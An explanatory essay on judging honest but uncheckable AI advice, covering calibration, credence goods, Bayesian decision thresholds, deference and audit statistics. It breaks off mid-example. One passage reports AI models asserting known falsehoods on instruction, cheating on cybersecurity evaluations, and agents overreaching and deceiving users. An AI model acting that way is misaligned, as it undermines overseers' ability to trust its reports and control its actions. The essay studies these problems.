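# How to use honest AI advice that cannot be checked

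## What does it mean for advice to be honest but uncheckable?

Advice is honest when the adviser says what it believes to be true and withholds nothing relevant. It is uncheckable when the recipient cannot tell whether it is true before acting on it, because checking would cost too much, take too long or require more understanding than the recipient has. Doctors, lawyers and car mechanics have always given such advice. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give it too, in the form of scientific conjectures, engineering designs and medical diagnoses, often faster than anyone can test them. An honest system can still be wrong, and its user may not find out for years, if ever.

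Three imagined cases show how this happens in practice.

A number theorist is studying a sequence of whole numbers, and an AI system conjectures that no term after the twelfth is a perfect square. The system has computed ten million terms without finding an exception and reports 90% confidence. Neither of them has a proof, and the number theorist is about to spend two years on a theory that fails if the conjecture is false.

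An engineering firm needs an anchorage, the block and fittings that hold a cable to the ground, for a footbridge by the sea. An AI system proposes a new shape and a new alloy, and is 80% confident that the anchorage will last sixty years. Nobody has kept this alloy in salt water for longer than a few months.

A hospital doctor is treating a woman with fever, confusion and seizures. An AI system gives a 70% probability that she has autoimmune encephalitis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain. The antibody test takes ten days, and a negative result would not rule the disease out. The treatment suppresses the immune system, which is dangerous if the cause is an infection, but waiting is also dangerous.

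### Honesty, truth and calibration

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system as implications that hold for every statement S:

- honest: if the system states S, it believes S;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true;
- truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Sincere error is the case where the system is honest and its belief is false. (A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies all three definitions, so none of them guarantees that a system is any use.)

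*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a weather-reporting system as its running example, and a variation on it shows how honesty differs from truth. Suppose the wind gauge has jammed at zero and the system does not know it. If the system reports no wind during a gale, its report is honest but false. Now suppose the gauge has jammed at gale force on a calm day. If the system believes there is a gale but reports calm because its user would like to go sailing, it is being dishonest even though the report is true. Friedl and colleagues point out that even a system with limited knowledge can always be honest, but it cannot always be right. They also prove that in suitable environments honesty and truth coincide once a system is capable enough, provided that it is in a position to guess the answer correctly at all. Where the evidence leaves the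 answer open, an honest report can still be false, however capable the system is.

Their formal definition counts an answer as honest when it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. That is a low bar for advice. Suppose the system assigned 40% to autoimmune encephalitis, 35% to a viral infection and 25% to everything else. Naming the autoimmune disease would pass the test, even though the system put the chance of that answer being wrong at 60%. A doctor would badly need to know this, so an adviser that holds nothing relevant back has to give its confidence along with its answer.

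Calibration is the match between that stated confidence and how often the model is right. By the definition in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a model that states 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If it states 80% confidence that each of a hundred anchorages will last sixty years, about eighty should. If only fifty do, the model was overconfident, though it may have been sincere each time. Calibration can only be judged across many claims, so a single diagnosis cannot show whether a model is calibrated.

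Good calibration does not make advice informative, either. The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that are true. Suppose 20% of patients with this woman's symptoms have autoimmune encephalitis. A system that answered "20%" for each of them would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the doctor tell one patient from another. Measuring either calibration or the base rate requires ground truth for at least some cases. Ground truth is the answer established by the best available check, which may be an experiment, a formal proof or long follow-up of a patient.

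Researchers differ on whether honesty includes calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes it in a broader "epistemic honesty", along with a model's restraint in answering and its avoidance of unqualified false assertions. Keeping calibration separate lets us describe a system as both sincere and overconfident. Under either definition, honesty and accuracy diverge when measured. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluated language models for Dutch government work, found only a weak positive relation between factual accuracy and honesty. GPT-5 scored highest of all the evaluated models on accuracy and lowest on honesty.

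### What the assumption of honesty leaves open

If we assume that an adviser is honest, we rule out lies, selective omissions and answers chosen to please, but its advice can still be wrong. The adviser may not know the answer, because the first perfect square may be at term eleven million, where nobody has looked. It may be overconfident, treating ten million terms without an exception as stronger evidence than they are. It may have misunderstood the question, for example by assuming a fresh coat of paint every five years when the engineering firm wanted sixty years without maintenance. Its training data may be flawed, so that it learned past misdiagnoses in hospital records as facts.

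Training can also produce false beliefs more directly. Evans and colleagues observe that if training rewards both sincerity and a particular false answer, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. This is partly why they prefer standards of truthfulness to standards of honesty.

Flawed training data can also damage a model's honesty. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes trainers who label a model's answers right or wrong and get one label wrong. The rule "say what the trainer believes" then fits all the labels better than "tell the truth" does. Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of this. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will reproduce the evaluator's opinion instead of giving its own. Even flawless feedback during training cannot guarantee an honest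 system if the training strategy depends on behaviour alone. Sometimes it is unclear what honesty would even mean. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that the concept has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Anyone who treats an AI adviser as honest is therefore assuming something that training does not guarantee.

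The AI systems of 2026 meet the assumption of honesty in part. The MASK benchmark establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief, over 1,000 scenarios. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives normalised honesty scores of around 45% for several models and 88.3% for the best, gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of finished work than from earlier models, but a lower MASK score than other recent Claude models. The model would assert that the moon landing was faked when its instructions called for it, even though it had recognised in its reasoning that this was false and judged it "low-harm". A doctor who asks for a diagnosis does not pressure the model to contradict its beliefs, so these scores matter less here than what models report about their own conduct. *Cheating behaviour in frontier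 model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, which the institute thinks may partly reflect genuine misunderstanding. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Honesty is therefore a more reasonable approximation for a plain question about the world than for an agent's account of what it has done.

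Honest mistakes have become rarer but still happen. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate, or rate of unfounded statements, of 4.2%, down from 12.2%. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

### Why a check may be unavailable

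The most obvious obstacle is cost. The firm could build a full-size anchorage and load it until it breaks, but the test might cost more than the bridge. Another is delay, because no amount of money can make sixty years of sea air pass sooner. A third is lack of expertise. Evans and colleagues imagine a hunter-gatherer who has to judge the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The evidence exists, but the hunter-gatherer cannot use it. Finally, there may be no agreed standard of success. If the number theorist asks which of two theories is the more fruitful way to study the sequence, experts may disagree about what would count as a right answer. Researchers call a task hard to supervise when it lacks clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors in judging it.

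Whether advice can be checked, and what prevents it, depends on who is asking and when. The patient lacks the expertise to check the diagnosis, while the neurologist down the corridor has the expertise but not the ten days needed. For a hospital with no access to a suitable laboratory, the obstacle is cost. If an AI system found a 400-page proof of the conjecture, the number theorist's obstacle would become a lack of expertise, or the cost of hiring people who have it. If the system then wrote the proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program could verify it and the obstacle would largely disappear. It helps to know which obstacle applies, because more money would pay for a load test but would not supply a missing standard of success.

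You can't reliably tell how hard an answer is to check from how hard it was to find. Astronomers needed a long calculation to infer Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet is too faint for the naked eye, but Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, one degree from the calculated position. Friedl and colleagues use the episode to show how a better instrument can make something hidden observable.

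Computer programs, by contrast, are often harder to check than to write. A system can write a program in minutes, but establishing that no input will ever make it fail can take far longer. Friedl and colleagues discuss code with flaws too subtle for the engineer evaluating it to notice. A claim can also be harder to confirm than to refute. One perfect square beyond the twelfth term would disprove the conjecture, and anyone could verify it in seconds, but another ten million terms without a square would not prove the conjecture.

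### Credence goods

Economists met the same problem in markets for expert services. They sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before purchase, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it (examples from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality the buyer may never learn. If a mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, the car runs afterwards and the owner notices nothing. The customer can see whether the problem is fixed, but not whether a cheaper treatment would have fixed it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

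The diagnosis fits the class of credence goods well. If the woman recovers, the treatment may have cured her, or a viral infection may have cleared up despite it. The anchorage is formally an experience good, since use will reveal its quality. But the engineers who approve it will have retired by then, so for them it behaves like a credence good. The conjecture can change class. It is a credence good while there is no proof or counterexample, but a machine-checked proof makes it a search good, because the number theorist can inspect it before building anything on it.

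The economic literature is mostly about fraud, so its lessons need adjusting for an honest adviser. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. They take this as a sign that experts exploit customers who cannot check. Many of the remedies they describe, such as separating doctors from pharmacies, remove the expert's reason to cheat, which an honest adviser doesn't have. A warranty would still compensate the firm for a failed anchorage, but it would not help the firm tell in advance which one will fail.

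The value of checking also depends on the adviser's interests. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a buyer who can pay to verify an expert's recommendation. The buyer gains nothing when verification is free or prohibitively expensive, and both sides benefit only at intermediate costs. That result depends on the expert setting prices in his own interest. If an adviser has no such interest, cheaper verification can only help the user.

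Experts differ in their ability to make a diagnosis, and an expert's ability may be known only to that expert. Honesty does not remove this problem, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention in a footnote but leave aside as less specific to these markets. An AI adviser may not know its own ability either, in which case it will misjudge its reliability and report that misjudgment in good faith.

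## How far should an honest adviser's word change a decision?

A drug company has 1,000 proposed drug targets, molecules in the body that a new medicine might act on to treat a disease. In the company's experience, about 5% of such proposals work. The company asks an AI system for an honest opinion on each target. The system endorses 60% of the targets that work and 10% of those that do not.

Of the 1,000 targets, 50 work, and the system endorses 30 of them. It also endorses 95 of the 950 that do not work, so 30 of its 125 endorsements are right, or 24%. Of the 875 targets it does not endorse, 20 work, or about 2%. An endorsed target is almost five times as likely to work as the average target, which has a 5% chance. About three in four endorsed targets still fail, and the company cannot tell which.

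This calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let b be the base rate, s the share of working targets that the adviser endorses, and f the share of failing targets that it endorses. An endorsed target then works with probability

p = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the advice, the odds that a target works are 1 to 19. Endorsements are six times as common among working targets as among failing ones (60% against 10%), so an endorsement multiplies the odds by six. The new odds are 6 to 19, which is again 24%. Statisticians call the multiplier the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the advice separately from the base rate. The same adviser gives very different results when the base rate changes:

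| Base rate | Probability that an endorsed target works | Probability that an unendorsed target works |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 24% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |

If the company also uses AI to propose targets, its list may grow from a thousand careful proposals to a hundred thousand speculative ones. The share of good targets would probably fall, and each endorsement would then be weaker evidence, even though the adviser was no worse than before.

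When most proposals fail, reducing false endorsements does more to make endorsements reliable than finding every working target. If the system endorsed all the working targets instead of 60% of them, 34% of its endorsed targets would work. If it still endorsed only 60% of them but halved its false endorsements, from 10% of the failing targets to 5%, 39% would work.

An adviser's stated probability already allows for a base rate, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose the AI system that gave the patient a 70% chance of autoimmune encephalitis learned from hospitals where 20% of patients with her symptoms have the disease. The evidence in her case then raised the odds from 1:4 to 7:3, a likelihood ratio of about 9.3. In a hospital where only 5% of such patients have the disease, the same evidence gives odds of 9.3:19, or a probability of about 33%. If the system has already allowed for the hospital's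 base rate, the doctor should keep the 70%, because correcting it would count the base rate twice.

### When is the probability high enough to act?

Whether 24% is high enough depends on what the company could gain and lose. Let G be the gain from acting if the advice is right, and L the loss from acting if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If the advice is right with probability p, acting brings an average return of pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

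p > L / (G + L).

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the company should act when the advice is more likely right than wrong. If the loss is nine times the gain, it should act only when the advice is more than 90% likely to be right.

The company could test an endorsed target in cells or start a full development programme. The cell experiment costs $100,000. If the target works, the company can sell the result for a net gain of $1 million, and if it fails, the company loses only the $100,000. A full programme would bring a net gain of $200 million if the target works, but an unrecoverable loss of $100 million if it fails.

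| | Cell experiment | Development programme |
|---|---|---|
| Probability needed to act | 9% | 33% |
| Act without advice (5%)? | No | No |
| Act on an endorsement (24%)? | Yes | No |
| Most that a perfect test of an endorsed target is worth | $76,000 | $48 million |

For the cell experiment, the advice changes the decision. Without it, the company would run no experiments, since running all 1,000 would lose $45 million on average. With it, the company runs 125 experiments, gains $30 million from the 30 targets that work and loses $9.5 million on the 95 that fail. The company makes $20.5 million even though about three in four endorsements are wrong, and it doesn't have to check any of them before acting. An endorsement alone is not enough to justify the development programme.

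The last row of the table shows what it would be worth to find out the truth first. With a perfect test, the company would act only on targets that work, for an average return of pG. What the test adds depends on what the company would have done without it:

- If it would not have acted, its return would have been zero, so the test adds pG.
- If it would have acted anyway, its return would have been pG − (1 − p)L, so the test adds (1 − p)L, the average loss it avoids.

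A perfect test is worth the smaller of these two amounts, min(pG, (1 − p)L). Real tests make mistakes, so they can't be worth more than this. The value is highest when p is at the threshold for acting, where acting and not acting have the same expected value.

At 24%, a perfect test before the cell experiment is worth at most $76,000, which is less than the experiment costs, so it makes more sense to run the experiment. Before the development programme, a perfect test is worth up to $48 million. Without the endorsement, it would have been worth only $10 million, because the target would probably have failed anyway. So even when advice is too weak to justify an expensive step, it can show where testing is worth paying for.

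The same arithmetic can show that it is best neither to follow the advice nor to pay for a test. The engineering firm's AI system was 80% confident in its anchorage design. Suppose the design would save $1 million if it worked and cost $10 million if it failed. The firm would need to be 91% sure of the design to justify building it, so it should not rely on the system's confidence alone. Even a perfect test would be worth at most $800,000, the value of an 80% chance of saving $1 million. If a convincing load test costs $1 million, the firm should use a conventional anchorage without finding out whether the system's design would have worked.

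### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

All these calculations depend on how often the adviser is right, and a recipient who cannot check the advice may not know that either. When experts disagree, a layperson can try to settle the question itself or try to find out which expert is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes settling the question as extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, therefore asks what a novice could learn about the experts. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

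- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and professional licences;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman wrote about people, and the sources do not all carry over equally well to an AI adviser.

Arguments are hard for a novice to use even when the expert is human, because many of them rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. A novice can still notice when one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, in which case the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. They are hardly a sign at all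 with language models, which can defend a false answer as quickly and fluently as a true one.

Agreement adds evidence only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a novice who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more by counting the followers. He proves a more general point with Bayes' rule. Suppose a second expert would agree with the first 80% of the time when the first is right, and also 80% of the time when the first is wrong. The agreement then has a likelihood ratio of one and should change nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle is not true in general. But in the 80% case, the result follows directly from Bayes' rule. Asking one AI system the same question twenty times can come close to that case, if its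 errors repeat. Agreement between different models is harder to interpret.

Benchmark scores and reports from outside evaluators serve as credentials for AI systems. A medical licence is informative partly because people who can pass the examinations can usually do the related work. That assumption is riskier for an AI system, which may do well on examination questions and badly on a closely related task. Goldman also argues that if an expert has proved reliable, a novice can reasonably infer that the people the expert trained are reliable too. The same inference from one version of an AI model to the next is less dependable, as the mixed results of Claude Mythos 5.1 on factual questions showed.

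Evidence about interests still matters when an adviser is honest because, as Goldman points out, interests can distort what experts sincerely believe as well as what they say. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI system that learned about drugs from such reports could absorb their bias and pass it on without being dishonest. A recipient therefore has reason to ask where the system's training data came from and who paid for the research, even if the system has nothing to gain.

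Goldman puts the most hope in track records, which are also the source of evidence that carries over best to AI. He argues that novices can judge a track record because a claim they cannot check at one time may be obvious at another. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who could not have repaired an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. If an expert keeps being right about such things, and the questions had many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation.

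An AI system can build such a record far faster than a person, because a tester can give it thousands of old cases in a day and compare its answers with what happened. This works only if the outcomes were not in its training data, and only for kinds of question whose answers eventually become known. The engineering firm could test the system on corrosion over five years, but there is no track record for sixty-year predictions about the new alloy.

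### Letting the adviser decide

So far the recipient has treated advice as evidence and kept the decision, but they could instead let the adviser decide. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses this choice to define deference. You defer to an adviser if you would rather use the adviser's probabilities than your own, whatever the decision. The gains and losses remain yours, and the paper compares the arrangement to giving someone power of attorney.

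This definition solves a problem with advisers who doubt themselves. The traditional principle of deference, Reflection, requires you to adopt whatever probabilities the expert turns out to have. It fails if the expert is unsure of being the expert. Suppose a doctor's patient has either an autoimmune disease or an infection, and the doctor thinks the two equally likely. If the disease is autoimmune, a sound adviser would put 90% on that. If it is an infection, a sound adviser would put 80% on infection. Now suppose an AI system puts 90% on autoimmune disease. It then gives infection a 10% chance, so it must also give a 10% chance that a sound adviser would answer differently.

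The doctor cannot copy all of this system's probabilities. If she supposes that its answer is the sound one, she must be 100% certain that it is, but the system is only 90% certain. Under Reflection, she therefore could not defer to the system at all. Yet she has good reason to let it decide. Whichever disease the patient has, a sound adviser gives it a higher probability than her own 50%. If she had to bet on the diagnosis at even odds, a sound adviser would choose correctly, while she would expect only to break even by choosing for herself.

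Under a weaker principle, New Reflection, she adopts the probabilities the adviser would have if it learned that it was the expert. This allows the adviser to doubt itself, but Dorst and colleagues show that it also permits deference to an adviser that is always wrong. Such an adviser might put 80% on infection whenever the disease is autoimmune, and 80% on autoimmune disease whenever it is an infection. Learning that it was the expert would also reveal to the adviser which disease the patient has. Its updated opinion would therefore be perfect, and it would satisfy New Reflection, even though anyone who bet on its actual opinion would lose every time.

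Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between these two, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t, if you learn that the adviser's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t as well:

E(X | the adviser's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E stands for your own average expectation. They prove that you satisfy this principle exactly when you would hand over every decision. They also prove that it is equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

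An adviser deciding for the company would act whenever its probability exceeded L/(G + L), which can serve as the threshold t in the principle. If the company totally trusts the adviser, then learning that the adviser's probability is above t will put the company's own probability above t too, so the company will agree with the decision to act.

An adviser can be too overconfident to make a decision and still give advice well worth having. Suppose the drug company's system attaches at least 80% confidence to every endorsement, but only 24% of endorsed targets work. If the system made the decisions, it would start a development programme for every target it endorsed, because 80% is far above the 33% required. Each programme would lose $28 million on average. The company should not let this system decide, but it can still use the endorsements to choose which cell experiments to run, and earn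 the same $20.5 million as before.

You can trust an adviser on every yes-or-no question and still have reason not to trust its decisions. Dorst and colleagues construct a case with three possible outcomes in which you would follow the adviser's lead on any single claim, even after some of the outcomes have been ruled out. One gamble pays 29 in one outcome and loses 3 or 13 in the others. The adviser would always accept it, but by your own probabilities it loses 0.26 on average. So even if you trust an AI system to predict whether a design will fail, you may not be able to trust it to weigh several kinds of failure, some worse than others.

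Most trust is also limited to a subject. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the paper, describes a weather forecaster who always gives a 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% chance of rain. You think she is slightly overconfident, so when she says 75%, you believe 70%. You would still rather let her decide whether you take an umbrella than decide without hearing her forecast, because she knows much more than you do. But it is better still to hear the forecast, adjust it to 70% and decide for yourself.

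### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what to do with your own reasons once you have heard from someone who knows better. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that you should set them aside if you judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out yourself. The authority's belief then replaces your other reasons instead of adding to them, which philosophers call pre-emption. Zagzebski developed the view mainly to defend belief on the authority of people and communities, including religious ones, but she accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority too. In her earlier book, *Epistemic Authority*, even a strategy can be one.

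In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues against the same view as applied to AI systems. On this view, a doctor who recognises that a diagnostic system is more reliable than she is should replace her own reasons with its verdict.

The best argument for replacing one's own judgment with the adviser's is based on track records. Suppose a system answers 90% of yes-or-no diagnostic questions correctly, a doctor answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 34 times, and the system will be right in about 27 of those and the doctor in 7. If she always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. If she gives her own opinion some weight by following it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only 80% of the time.

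Arnon Keren objects that people have a third option: they can suspend judgment when they disagree with the authority, and so avoid some false beliefs. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also suspend judgment and report that the evidence is inconclusive, and that you will still do best by believing when it believes and suspending judgment when it does. She allows that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about having true ones could reasonably suspend judgment more often. For decisions, the action threshold already accounts for this, because the probability required for action rises with the possible loss.

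Lange's main reply to the track-record argument is that an authority may not have considered everything you know. Suppose the system gives a patient a 70% chance of autoimmune encephalitis, and the doctor then learns from the family that the patient has just returned from a region with an outbreak of viral encephalitis, which nobody had entered in her record. If such a trip is five times as likely for a patient with a viral infection as for one with the autoimmune disease, and infection is the only alternative, the odds of autoimmune disease fall from 7:3 to 7:15, a probability of about 32%. Although the system is usually more accurate than the doctor, she would be wrong to ignore the trip.

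Lange calls the alternative a total evidence view: the system's output is one reason among the user's others, though often a very weighty one. The best support for it is Bayes' rule, which requires a person to use all the evidence available. Replacing the user's reasons with the system's can discard evidence even when the two agree. Jäger (2016) uses this kind of case against Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*. Suppose the number theorist started with even odds on the conjecture about perfect squares, and the AI system's ten million computed terms support 90%. If she also has an independent argument that is three times as likely to turn up if the conjecture is true than if it is false, the odds become 27 to 1, or 96%, but she would stay at 90% if she replaced her reasons with the system's.

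A defender of replacement can answer that the recipient should give the new fact to the system and ask again. If the system then properly accounts for the patient's journey, its revised answer reflects everything the doctor knows. Lange accepts this as one way to bring a user's reasons back in. It works well for a travel history, but less well for doubts about the system itself or for a surgeon's sense that something looks wrong, which may be hard to put into words.

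A defender of replacement can also point out that people are poor judges of their own exceptions. In the example above, when the doctor disagrees with the system, the odds that she is right are only 7 to 27. To justify overruling it, her evidence for an exception must be about four times as likely to appear when she is right as when the system is. An unreported journey to an outbreak area could meet that standard. A general feeling of confidence would not, if she feels just as confident in the cases she gets wrong. The case for adding one's own reasons depends heavily on how often experts can pick out such exceptions, which Lange does not measure.

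Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that neither replacing your reasons with the adviser's word nor adding the adviser's word to them is right as a general policy. This fits the arithmetic. If the adviser has already used all your evidence well, weighing your own reasons again would count them twice. If you have evidence that the adviser lacks, you should add it, with as much weight as its likelihood ratio warrants. With an AI system, it is hard to tell which situation you are in, because you often cannot see what evidence the system used.

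In practice, Lange's own rule is close to replacement. By default the user defers to a system that has shown itself more reliable, and withholds or reconsiders that deference in any of four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
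- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

No one could apply these conditions without numbers. If a system is right 90% of the time and a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, the system will still repeat some errors, but a doctor who stopped deferring to it for that reason would be wrong more often. Recurring errors should count against the system where they make it less reliable than the alternative, for instance in one group of patients.

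Lange adds that people who keep reasoning for themselves will keep the skill to notice when a system has gone wrong, which they may lose if they always defer to it. Judging each decision separately misses this benefit. A hospital might accept slightly less accurate diagnoses today so that its doctors could still recognise a failure in five years, but it would need to know how much accuracy it was giving up.

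Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for this kind of default deference, which include sustained accuracy in the relevant domain and continuing checks on that accuracy. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, provided they have been through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question an unusual result.

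## What do checked answers show about unchecked ones?

The drug company could weigh its AI system's endorsements because it knew how often the system endorsed good and bad targets. Somebody had to find that out by checking some of the system's answers and assuming the rest were like them. How reasonable that assumption is depends on how they chose the answers to check.

The simplest method is to check a random sample of the answers. Suppose an AI system has answered 10,000 questions, and an expert checks 60 randomly chosen answers and finds them all correct. If 5% of the system's answers were wrong, the probability of this result would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. A system that was wrong at least 5% of the time would therefore pass this audit less than one time in twenty. Statisticians describe this result by saying they are 95% confident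 that the error rate is below 5%.

The exact limit is 4.9%, the error rate e at which (1 − e)^60 equals 5%. If an audit of n answers finds no errors, the limit is close to 3/n. Ruling out an error rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 correct answers in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. One error among the 60 answers would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The size of the batch hardly matters, since 60 checks provide about as much information about ten million answers as about 10,000. Audits are therefore useful when checking every answer would cost too much. An engineering firm that could not afford to test each of 5,000 AI designs to destruction might still be able to afford testing 60.

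Even after a clean audit, as many as 490 of the 10,000 answers could be wrong, and the expert would not know which. The result also applies only to the batch she sampled. If she had picked the 60 answers she found easiest to check, she would have learned the error rate only for easily checked questions.

### Combining an audit with the system's own answers

Sometimes the aim is to learn how common something is. Suppose a research funder wants to know what share of the claims in some field are true. An AI system judges 10,000 of them and calls 30% true. Experts then check another 200 claims, drawn at random from the same source, which the system has also judged:

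| | Experts find it true | Experts find it false |
|---|---|---|
| System calls it true | 44 | 16 |
| System calls it false | 4 | 136 |

The funder could accept the system's figure of 30%, which is precise but may be biased. It could also ignore the system and use the experts' figure of 48 in 200, or 24%, which is unbiased but rests on few claims. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two:

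1. Take the system's average over the large batch, which is 30%.
2. Use the audited claims to measure the system's bias. It wrongly says "true" in 8% of them and wrongly says "false" in 2%, so it overstates the share of true claims by 6 percentage points.
3. Subtract the bias from the average, which gives 24%.
4. Calculate a margin of error that allows for chance in both the audit and the large batch.

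If f is the system's judgment of a claim (1 for true, 0 for false), Y is the truth, n is the number of audited claims and N is the number of claims in the large batch, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N).

The difference f − Y is 1 for 8% of the audited claims, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of f is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With n = 200 and N = 10,000, these variances give a margin of 4.4 points. The margin for the audit alone depends on the variance of Y. That variance is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824, which gives a margin of 5.9 points. To reach 4.4 points without the system, the experts would have needed to check about 363 claims instead of 200.

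The method gains precision because the system's errors vary less than the truth does. It needs no assumptions about how the system works, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians and regression coefficients. But it assumes that the audited claims come from the same distribution as the unaudited ones, and that nobody used the audited claims to train the system. It estimates only the share of claims that are true, so the funder still doesn't know which ones are true.

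If the system is bad enough, using its answers is worse than ignoring them. Suppose it had judged each claim by tossing a coin. The correction would still remove its bias, but its errors would vary more than the truth does, and the margin would grow to 9.2 points. A later version of the method, called PPI++, therefore gives the system's answers a weight, λ:

estimate = audit average + λ × (system's average over the large batch − system's average over the audited claims).

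A weight of zero gives the audit alone, and a weight of one gives the original method. In the funder's case the best weight is about 0.69, which narrows the margin from 4.4 points to 3.9.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPI++ is certain to improve on the audit alone only when the number of checked cases is large, although the PPI++ paper says it always does. The user has to estimate the best weight from the checked cases, and when there are few of them, a poor estimate may do more harm than the system's answers do good. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the system's answers and the truth is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. This minimum is 0.24 with 20 checked cases and 0.07 with 200. The funder's system has a correlation of 0.76, which is high enough, but someone with 20 checked cases may not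 know whether theirs is. Mani and colleagues also find that using the same cases to set the weight and to make the estimate tends to produce margins that are too narrow. Splitting the cases into two halves avoids this, but raises the required correlation with 20 cases to 0.35.

When there are many unchecked cases, a good system reduces the number of checks needed by a share roughly equal to R², the square of that correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this rule of thumb. For the funder, R² is about 0.57, so 86 checks would give the same precision as 200 without the system. Even with an R² of 0.9, a tenth of the checks would still be needed. The paper also shows that, for estimating an average, this reduction is close to the largest that any unbiased method can achieve with the same predictions, so a better formula would not remove the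 need for an audit.

### Choosing a shortlist

The drug company needs to know which targets to pursue as well as how many of them work. It could ask the system to score each target and pursue those above 90%, but this can go badly wrong even if the system is right 90% of the time on average.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) demonstrates this with a set of molecules of which only 3% were active against HIV. Jin and Candès used a standard technique that guarantees that 90% of predictions are correct, and selected every molecule it marked as definitely active. About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. When they raised the guarantee to 99%, more than 35% were still inactive. This happens because the guarantee covers all the molecules, most of which are easy to get right. A method can be wrong about 100 out of 1,000 molecules and still be right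 90% of the time. If those 100 were inactive molecules that it selected along with 25 active ones, 80% of its selections would be wrong.

Jin and Candès therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected candidates that turn out to be false. Their method, conformal selection, compares each new candidate with candidates whose outcomes are already known. Suppose the company has tested 999 targets and wants to choose from 1,000 new ones, with a false discovery rate of at most 10%. The system scores all of them. For each new target, the company calculates

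p = (1 + number of tested failures that scored at least as high) / (number of tested targets + 1).

This is a p-value. A low p-value means that few known failures scored as high as the new target. If two tested failures scored that high, p = 3/1,000 = 0.003.

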